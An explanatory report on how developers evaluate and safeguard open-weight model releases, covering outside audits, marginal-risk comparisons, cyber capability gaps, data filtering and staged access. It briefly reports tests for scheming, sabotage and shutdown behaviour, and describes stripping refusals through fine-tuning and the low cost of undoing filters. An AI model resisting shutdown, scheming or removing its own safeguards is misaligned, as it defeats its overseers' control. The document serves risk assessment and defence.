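A developer that has spent a year on a model wants to release it, and its own testers may share its blind spots. OpenAI asked several outside groups to examine its plan for gpt-oss, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) reported making 17 recommendations, six of which it classed as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17, while METR counted eight.

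The review improved the tests. METR had asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so the result mattered a lot. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again.

But the review was narrow. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR initially saw a draft of the method and transcripts from a different model, o4-mini. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but said this did not change its conclusions.

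*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties to the company, choose their own criteria and see non-public information, including the model's internals. Companies often resist such access to protect trade secrets, but this reason is weaker for a developer that is about to publish its weights.

Outside testing takes weeks, and new models can come out in that time. SecureBio's comparison for gpt-oss left out two major open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, because they were released after the analysis was complete. Developers can save time by giving outside testers a version from late in training while they run their own tests, provided someone also tests the final version.

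### Recording the decision

The record should let an outsider work out why the developer released the model. It needs to identify the exact version tested, the attackers assumed, the tools and number of attempts allowed, the scores before and after modification, and the people who made the decision. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three closed models against STREAM, a reporting standard, and found that all three had gaps, though each included useful details that the other two lacked.

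Tse and colleagues sort the possible decisions into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for modified versions of the model, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it in stages, and in the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

They also say a developer should repeat its tests after a material change in the training data, later training, design, tool use or release method. Mistral's extra training of Large 4 after the preview would surely have counted as such a change. OpenAI's researchers tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which they expected to be about as capable as the released one.

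Without a record of the tests, a developer may reuse an old result for a model that has changed, and outsiders can't check whether the evidence supported the release. Writing the record takes little time if the testers kept notes. It should also list which modifications the testers tried, because, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* warns, a model can pass even though modified versions of it would fail, and nobody is obliged to test those versions.

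### The Inkling assessment

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, followed a similar procedure in 2026 for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of internal tests. The first covered weapons and hacking, including whether the models could apply relevant knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered misuse more broadly. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in text, images and audio, across 17 languages. This pairing could also reveal whether a model refused too many harmless requests.

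Four outside organisations had early access to the models. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the models treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide or with eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models detected that they were being tested. None found a capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that already posed by existing open models. Where safeguards were the relevant question, none found them to be meaningfully weaker.

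Thinking Machines also trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests. The variants provided no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

This assessment covered more kinds of harm than the gpt-oss study, but its worst-case test seems to have been weaker. Thinking Machines described removing the refusals but did not describe further training to make the variants better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI's test included. It reported the results in phrases such as "in line with other open-weight models" rather than in scores, so readers can't tell how close the comparison was. The conclusion also depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available, so it would be less reassuring if the existing models were too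 dangerous.

### How many developers test this way

Most developers of open-weight models appear to do much less. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argued that existing tests mostly suit closed models and fail to account for the particular risks of open weights. They proposed four "proportional evaluation" approaches and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Some developers may have run tests they didn't disclose, but users and regulators can't rely on those.

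The framework by Tse and colleagues cites the RAND work and starts from the same objection to borrowing tests from closed models. RAND's four approaches provide a standard for checking existing releases, while the framework guides a developer from the first plans to the period after release. It treats worst-case fine-tuning tests as necessary. Zhang's attributes cover only the choice of attackers, but in much more detail than the framework does. None of this work sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The framework relies instead on a "holistic judgment" that also accounts for how well society could cope with an attack.

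Researchers from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), which makes the GLM models, wrote the framework. At least one major open-weight developer has therefore publicly backed a demanding standard, and people can now check its releases against it. The framework deliberately leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That choice is hard to reconcile with Concordia AI's own shutdown test of a DeepSeek model, which behaved worse without the provider's guardrails.

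Not every small model needs the full procedure. A university that publishes a small translation model, for example, shouldn't have to spend a million dollars testing whether terrorists could misuse it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing how much a test can reveal against its burden on the developer, and choosing the lighter of two equally effective tests. Tse and colleagues similarly want the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models, and only a simplified evaluation for models well below that level.

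### Signs of a weak test

A model can seem safer than it is if testers put little effort into drawing out its abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared how much effort leading developers made. One reported giving its model 30 attempts at each hacking challenge and another 12, while several reported no tests at all. A reviewer should check whether the model had suitable tools and enough attempts, and whether its scores were still rising when the testers stopped. For example, OpenAI had gpt-oss answer the same biology questions many times and took the most common answer, but this brought no improvement.

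Reporting how often the model refuses without giving scores for a version without refusals is also a bad sign. Even when developers include such a version, the retraining may have damaged it, so that it seems harmless because it has become worse at everything. OpenAI's researchers guarded against this by checking that the version without refusals still did well on general science questions.

The third warning sign is the lack of a stopping rule, a result chosen in advance that would make the developer withhold the weights. Without one, a company that wants to release its model can decide that almost any score is low enough. Neither of the two assessments described here had a public rule. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology beforehand, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Thinking Machines released Inkling without publishing its stop conditions,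 but promised to publish them later.

METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. It recognises that this is difficult when new tests keep appearing, so it suggests that developers could instead update the thresholds regularly, as long as they show them to the public or outside reviewers before running the tests that depend on them.

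## Comparing a new model with what is already public

Thinking Machines released Inkling partly because it judged the model's marginal risk to be low, since anyone could already download open models that were about as dangerous.

When deciding whether to publish a model's weights, a developer can estimate the marginal risk, which is the harm it expects if it publishes them minus the harm it expects if it doesn't. Only this difference counts against the release. Suppose an attack that would cause $1 billion in damage has a 2% chance of happening each year without the release and a 2.3% chance with it. The release raises the expected harm from $20 million to $23 million a year, and the developer can weigh the added $3 million a year against the benefits.

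Nobody knows these probabilities so precisely for a real model. The rule is still useful because it stops people from blaming a model for harm that would have happened anyway, and shows which facts they need.

### The evidence each step needs

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) divides the comparison into six steps adapted from computer security. The paper applies them to two kinds of misuse: finding flaws in software and making sexual images of real people without their consent. The table gives the evidence for each step and the paper's answers in early 2024.

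| Step | Evidence needed | Finding software flaws | Sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do it, how, and with what resources | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups |
| Existing tools | How much harm people already do without open models | Automatic flaw-finding tools had existed for years | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
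| Existing defences | What limits the harm now | Layers of security; rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms remove known images |
| Added harm | Signs that open models let people do more, or do it more easily | No known case of successful use | Several real incidents; much easier for non-experts than Photoshop |
| New defences | Whether defenders can adapt | The same models can help defenders | Difficult, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
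| Uncertainty | Assumptions that could change the answer | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Better safeguards can't reach models already released |

They concluded that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws but considerable risk when used to make sexual images. In both cases, nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

Added harm is the hardest step to establish. Developers can estimate it before release with an uplift trial, while incident records show it only afterward. A high score on a biology test is not enough to establish it, because the model may be repeating facts that anyone can look up. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still didn't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

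The answers also go out of date. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI used the open model GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it. This was a researchers' test, but it makes the 2024 answer on finding software flaws hard to rely on now.

Even a sound estimate of marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that their framework doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release and can't cover kinds of harm nobody has thought of.

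### How small additions accumulate

The main objection to judging models by marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) warned that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable by itself.

Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that is at most 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already public. Ten releases that each use the full 5% would raise the danger by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though every developer followed the rule. Fifteen would more than double it. The releases can come from different companies, so this could happen within a year or two.

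Current tests could easily miss a 5% improvement. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model solved 39.3% of a set of hacking challenges, with a standard error of 2.9 points. A model 5% better would solve about 41.3%, a difference smaller than the standard error. Ten developers in a row could each release a model 5% better than the last and honestly report finding no clear increase.

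Better defences would slow the rise in danger. If they reduced the danger by 3% between releases, it would be only about 20% above its starting level by the tenth model. But the rule itself gives nobody a reason to build those defences.

One remedy is to compare every new model with what was public on a fixed date. If the limit is 20% above that baseline, the first three releases in the example pass and the fourth, at about 22%, is delayed. This slows development more as time goes on, because developers may have to hold back models that barely differ from ones their rivals have already published. Moving the date forward reduces these delays but lets the danger accumulate again. With a 20% limit and a new baseline every year, the danger could still double in four years.

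Another remedy is an absolute limit, which depends on what a model would let someone do, regardless of what other models are available. OpenAI's "High" level in biology, which gpt-oss stayed below, is one such limit. An absolute limit causes little delay for models below it, because developers don't have to test other companies' models for comparison, but it rules out releasing any model above it, even if an equally dangerous one is already public. If the limit were 50% above the starting point, eight of the ten releases would go ahead and the ninth would not.

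An absolute limit is difficult to set because somebody has to decide how much danger is too much instead of just comparing two scores. Setting one seems worthwhile for harms like a pandemic, where a single attack could be catastrophic. For fraud or spam, where defenders can watch the damage and respond, comparing each model with existing ones is probably enough.

### How far open models trail closed ones

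How much a release adds also depends on how closely open models follow closed ones. The most detailed public measurement of this gap for hacking is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI tested two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for older closed models that had done about as well.

The evaluation used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding flaws in programs and attacking websites. Eighteen needed a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years of security experience, 19 someone with three to ten, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels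 of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

AISI also tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking. From the tasks and ranges together, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

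The open models were also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI did not run the open models on the developers' own services, so its actual costs may have differed. Price affects marginal risk because an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though each attempt would be less likely to get far.

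AISI considered the ranges weaker evidence than the narrow tasks. It had fewer of them, and it couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it was bad at hacking or bad at long plans. The ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It added that the results didn't predict whether open models would repeat the sudden jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

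### The American assessments and later measurements

CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in the same month, running the weights on its own servers. It found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, which agrees with AISI's result on narrow tasks. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks.

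The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July, a few days before its developer, Moonshot, was due to release the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The institutes called these results preliminary and based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

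Others have measured the gap in different ways. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported results from a version of the index for hacking and warned that some scores came from only a few tests. Raschka counts back from the day an open model's weights came out to the first day a public closed model had reached the same score. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives CAISI's earlier result for another open model. The newest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), used three new ranges with stronger security.

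| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, ranges | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking, new ranges | About 5 months |
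| Digital Watch, on tests in April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months when the weights came out, 3 months by 3 December |

Raschka's two figures differ because the lag grows every day until somebody publishes a better open model. His method also counts only closed models that have been released, and companies may have had equally good unreleased ones earlier.

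### Why the gap depends on the ability

In Epoch AI's figures, open models appear to be further behind in hacking than in general ability, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. One likely reason is that developers concentrate on different skills. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model for coding, and much of hacking is coding.

Kimi K3 was only about three months behind the best closed models in general ability when its weights came out, but it was much worse at building attacks. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation (training a model on another model's answers) might explain this. If closed models refuse to write attacks, their answers will contain few examples of attacks to train on. This explanation is plausible for Kimi K3 but harder to reconcile with GLM-5.2's result.

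The choice of test also matters, because a test can't show which model is ahead when most models get nearly everything right. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, about the same as the closed model Claude Opus 4.8. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

Biology tests may have the same problem. Zhang notes that in August 2025 gpt-oss-120b scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Rival open models did about as well, and the best models were within five points of human experts. By that measure open models had almost caught up with closed ones in biology, but answering questions about laboratory work is only part of what an attacker must do. AISI warned that its results don't apply to abilities other than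 hacking, so a developer worried about biology needs a separate comparison.

### What the gap means for a release decision

An open model that only matches an older closed one may still give attackers their first chance to use that ability without anyone watching. CAISI measured the closed models' abilities with some of their safeguards switched off, while the public uses those models with the safeguards on. A four-month lag therefore doesn't measure how much danger a release adds, and "no better than existing closed models" is a weaker defence of a release than "no better than existing open models".

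More ability doesn't always lead to more harm. Lambert argued in the autumn of 2026 that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, the closed model that had caused alarm in April, and that little had visibly changed a month after GLM-5.3's release. He thought that if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, cyberattacks would have increased faster but not changed in kind. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, he wrote that he largely stood by this view but was "nervous about it".

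Open models can also become more dangerous while their lag behind closed models stays the same. AISI found in December that the gap had "broadly held" since July, but over the same period open models had become much better at hacking. If closed models improve quickly and open ones stay five months behind, the open ones improve just as quickly. This accumulation problem affects the advice from Tse and colleagues to base the amount of testing on how a model compares with closed models. A developer that always stays well behind could keep qualifying for light testing while its models grew more dangerous each year.

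The number of months an open model trails closed models matters less when closed models have just made a jump. Mythos Preview was only two months older than GLM-5.2, but it solved 65.6% of the hacking challenges, compared with 39.3% for GLM-5.2. An open developer that made up such a gap in one release would add far more risk than one that improved by a few points, even if both were four months behind.

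### Who chooses the baseline

The developer usually chooses the baseline and has an interest in the result. Kimi K3 looks unremarkable next to the best closed models, which got 11.5 steps further through The Last Ones on average. But it got six steps further than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model before it, and sometimes finished the attack. Both comparisons are accurate, but the second is more relevant to someone deciding whether to publish the weights, because attackers could already run GLM-5.2 without supervision.

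A developer can make its choice of baseline easier to check by reporting results against the strongest open model, closed models with their safeguards on, and a fixed older model. It should also compare running costs, since a new model with the same skills at a tenth of the price lets attackers make ten times as many attempts for the same money. Government institutes are better placed than the developer to choose a baseline, because they run the same tests on many companies' models and don't profit from the release.

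Even an honestly chosen baseline can mislead when a rival publishes first. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and releasing either would raise expected harm from $20 million to $30 million a year. Once one company has released its model, the other adds almost no expected harm by releasing its own. This holds if the rival's weights are public and the models are alike. The argument is much weaker if the rival has only announced a release, as Moonshot had with Kimi K3 for part of July, because the rival can still change its mind.

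The rule fails completely if both companies decide at the same time. Each expects the other to publish, so each calculates that its own release adds no harm, and together they add $10 million of harm a year. If both measured against a fixed baseline from before either release, each would count the full $10 million. But if only one company uses that baseline, it holds back its model, the other publishes, and the harm happens anyway.

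## Building safeguards into the weights

A developer whose model exceeds an absolute limit in biology has to hold back the weights, even if the model is harmless and useful in every other subject. If the developer could permanently remove the dangerous knowledge, it could release the rest of the model sooner without increasing the risk. Thinking Machines writes that each new defence "lets us open models that were previously too risky to release".

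Refusals and add-on filters are easy to remove, so researchers are working on three alternatives: keeping dangerous material out of the training data, training a model so that removed abilities are hard to restore, and confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete.

Most of this work takes place during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. A developer therefore has to choose its safeguards long before release. If a filter does not work, the developer may find out only when training ends and have to start again, which would take far more time than the filter was supposed to save.

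### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model that had never read about biological threats would stay ignorant after release. Their filter had three steps:

1. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats.
2. A program searched the training data for those terms. It kept documents with few or none of them, which made up about 92% of the total.
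3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and removed those it judged dangerous.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the third step and removed every document the search flagged, about 8% to 9% of the data.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on 550 billion tokens. When the models trained on filtered data had to judge possible answers about biological threats one at a time, they did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not fall. But the filter also removed many harmless documents, so it may have harmed the models in ways that standard tests don't measure.

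To test whether the filtered models would stay ignorant, the researchers retrained the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, in 10,000 steps. The University of Oxford estimated that this equals up to 25,000 scientific papers. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly eroded the added safeguards.

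Filtering did not stop the models from doing well in an "open-book" test, where the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to each question. Adding circuit breaking, a second safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

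The 305 million tokens of retraining equal only about 0.06% of the tokens used in pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in rented computing. An attacker would also need suitable text and the skill to train a model, which may be harder to get than the money.

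### Later tests of filtering

Studies in 2026 supported the finding that filtering training data outlasts safeguards added later, but they also showed how easily someone can reverse it. Maiwald's team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, studied protein language models. Biologists use these models to predict how proteins behave, and developers usually release the weights. The team removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data. This made the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but not in other proteins.

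Retraining on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for $47 to $79. That was three to six times what it cost for a model less than a quarter of the size, so Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models. They also concluded that filtering alone wasn't a robust safeguard, so developers may need to control access to the models or to the dangerous data.

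Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a model could still learn from the rest of a harmless article that contained a few unwanted phrases. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the compute.

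The more precise filter slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, which overlaps with medicine, but had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The model could also still recognise the unwanted subject. After training to refuse medical questions, the filtered model refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model. A developer could therefore use filtering and refusals together.

It is harder to tell how well filtering works in commercial models. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for gpt-oss, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts that filter as ineffective, citing OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's filter was too narrow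 or filtering works less well on a stronger model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep such details secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks.

### Making removed abilities hard to restore

Tamper-resistant training changes how the model learns as well as the data it learns from. In most versions, the developer starts with a finished model and trains it on two sets of examples, one to preserve ordinary abilities and one to disrupt dangerous ones. This is much cheaper than pretraining a new model, and the developer can do it shortly before release.

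The results have been poor. According to *Open Technical Problems*, developers often report that these methods withstand retraining on thousands of harmful examples, but in other researchers' tests the best last only several hundred steps. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering and found these late-stage defences largely unsuccessful. One likely reason is that late training hides knowledge without erasing it.

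In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved this work into pretraining, again using medicine as a stand-in. They first filtered out the most medical fifth of the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The ordinary steps helped preserve the model's other abilities.

The table compares this method with three others in models of about 1 billion parameters. The middle column shows how much medical text it takes to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much each model's error on biology questions rose, as a measure of harm to a neighbouring subject.

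| Safeguard | Medical text needed to undo it | Added error on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 100,000 tokens | 0.44 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after pretraining | 150,000 tokens | 1.13 |
| Filtering tokens | 230,000 tokens | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during pretraining | 2,090,000 tokens | 0.59 |

Suppression made the model about 20 times harder to retrain than filtering documents alone, with only slightly more damage to its knowledge of biology. The advantage grew with model size, from about three times in the smallest model. But retraining took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the text used in pretraining, and every safeguard in the study eventually failed. Glarou and Jaggi didn't test hazardous knowledge or models larger than about 1 billion parameters.

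These amounts aren't comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical prose, while O'Brien's team mainly tested whether a model could answer questions. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of a subject long before it learns the facts. A developer that reports how much retraining its safeguard withstood should therefore also say what the retrained model had to be able to do for the safeguard to count as broken.

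### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a separate part

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so a developer that wants to give vetted virologists a more knowledgeable version has to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM, a method meant to avoid the expense of that second training run. AE Studio did the research with Anthropic, and Dario Amodei cited it in his July 2026 statement as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

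The method works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer adds a small module to every layer of the model for each dangerous subject.
2. When the model reads general text, training updates its general part. Sometimes a module is also active, so that the model learns to work with or without it.
3. When the model reads about virology, for example, it uses both its general part and the virology module. Training always updates the module but updates the general part only some of the time, so most of the new knowledge collects in the module.
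4. After training, the developer can delete the module or leave it in.

For an open release, the developer would have to delete the dangerous modules before publishing the weights, because anyone could turn them back on if they were only switched off. The developer could still offer the complete model to vetted users through hosted access.

Roland and colleagues tested the method on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module reduced the model's ability in that subject about as much as filtering did, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. One training run produced 16 possible versions, since each of the four modules could be kept or deleted.

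GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. On the subjects they were supposed to lack, the filtered models were as capable as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, because they had learned from unlabelled documents that the filter missed. GRAM reached only the 60% point, since its modules absorbed much of that material. This could be an advantage for a developer that can't label trillions of tokens accurately, although a model at the 60% point still knows a lot about those subjects.

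The evidence that deleted knowledge stays deleted is weaker. Roland and colleagues retrained each model on only about 500,000 tokens, about 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*, and expected a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the lost ability. They tested models of up to 5 billion parameters but did not test how well the separation holds up when a developer later trains the model to follow instructions. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, but they still outperformed smaller models on those subjects.

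These results also come from the method's own developers. Another group developed a similar technique at about the same time, but used it to remove many individual facts from a model of a single size, so its work doesn't replicate the GRAM results. Independent tests are especially important here because outsiders have often broken tamper-resistant training that looked strong in its developers' tests. Anthropic wrote in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it had not used GRAM in any production model and wasn't sure it ever would.

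### Whether a model could work out what is missing

All three methods assume that a model can't easily rediscover what the developer removed. Thinking Machines acknowledges that a capable model might do so through general reasoning. The models studied are too small to rule this out. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* are less than 1% of the size of Mistral's Large 4.

The assumption is most plausible for biology. Much of what a biologist needs to know, such as which conditions keep a particular virus alive, comes from experiments. A model learns such facts from particular documents and, like a brilliant person without a laboratory, can't reliably deduce them. The protein study partly supports this. When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, the model became worse mostly at those families. But retraining the filtered model on non-viral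 data restored some of the lost ability, closing 63% of the gap in predicting viral mutations on one set of tests and 33% on another.

Hacking depends less on facts of this kind. The model often has access to the program it is attacking, so it can read the code, guess where a flaw might be and immediately test the guess. A developer could remove every article about break-ins, and the model would still find flaws because it is good at programming. Removing the programming skill as well would make the model useless for writing or defending software. GRAM's cybersecurity results don't settle the matter, because the researchers measured how well the model predicted text from research papers, not whether it could break into anything.

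Filtering also seems unsuited to changing how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues noted that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. They suspect filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime.

### The open problems that matter most for a release

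*Open Technical Problems* lists 16 unsolved problems, from choosing training data to tracing models after release. Five seem most likely to change a decision about whether to publish weights.

| Open problem | Why it matters for a release |
|---|---|
| Which kinds of harm can filtering prevent? | Evidence from biology can't justify releasing a model that is dangerous because of its hacking skills. |
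| Can dangerous abilities emerge from harmless data? | A developer has to test the finished model, however good the filter was. |
| Can training make a model resist tampering for longer? | Current methods fail too soon to justify releasing a model that would be too dangerous without them. |
| Can a model resist using dangerous information that it finds? | Users can connect an open model to a search engine, and no known safeguard against this survives retraining. |
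| Which modifications show the realistic worst case? | Most tests use only fine-tuning, but people can also combine models or alter the weights directly. |

Search tools may undo less of filtering's effect than the open-book test suggests. That test gave the model the right abstract, whereas a real user would have to find it. Human experts search for technical information better than novices do, so a model that lacks technical knowledge might also search badly. *Open Technical Problems* found no direct test of this in large models. A developer could run one by giving filtered and unfiltered versions of its model the same search tools and the same long task.

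Thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and nobody knows how much the difficulty of finding suitable data would slow an attacker down. A worst-case fine-tuning test should therefore assume that the attacker has a modest budget and some of the documents removed from the training data. If the model stays below the developer's limit under those conditions, the safeguard may justify an earlier release. If it passes only when the attacker lacks the documents, the decision depends on how hard they are to find.

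Attackers can use any public model, so filtering is most useful in a model more capable than any existing open one. The benefit lasts only until someone releases an equally capable unfiltered model.

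## Releasing in stages and giving defenders a head start

Filtering probably can't make a model bad at hacking without also making it bad at programming. But a developer can still control who first gets a model that is good at hacking. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and makes a decision before each step. If the first users are people who protect software, they get a head start, meaning time with a new capability before attackers can get it.

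OpenAI described its 2019 rollout of GPT-2 as a "staged release". It published the weights of a 124-million-parameter version in February, a 355-million version in May, a 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. The May release included sample outputs from all four versions, so researchers could build detectors for machine-written text before the largest version came out. The blog post *Staged release* notes that the term has since become vaguer. Each of OpenAI's steps gave everyone a stronger model, whereas developers now often start by giving a few users access, or by leaving out some features.

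### The steps of access

The steps in this table come from Thinking Machines, which plans to use them for its own open-weight models. The company has not yet published what evidence it would require before moving from one step to the next, so the conditions in the last column are only suggestions.

| Step | What the developer learns | What it can still reverse | Evidence that could justify the next step |
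|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for vetted partners | Which flaws the model finds in real software | Partners' access, but not what they have learned | Partners have fixed the worst flaws and users have installed the fixes |
| Monitored hosted access for the public | How people try to misuse the model | Anyone's access, and faults in the model or its filters | The model could not have given misusers much more help than existing open models |
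| Hosted fine-tuning | What the model becomes when customers train it | Access to the customised versions, which stay on the provider's computers | No customised version exceeds the developer's limit for dangerous abilities |
| Inspection by vetted researchers | How the model works inside, and how easily someone could remove its safeguards | Access, if the weights stay on the developer's computers | Researchers who alter the weights can't push the model over that limit |
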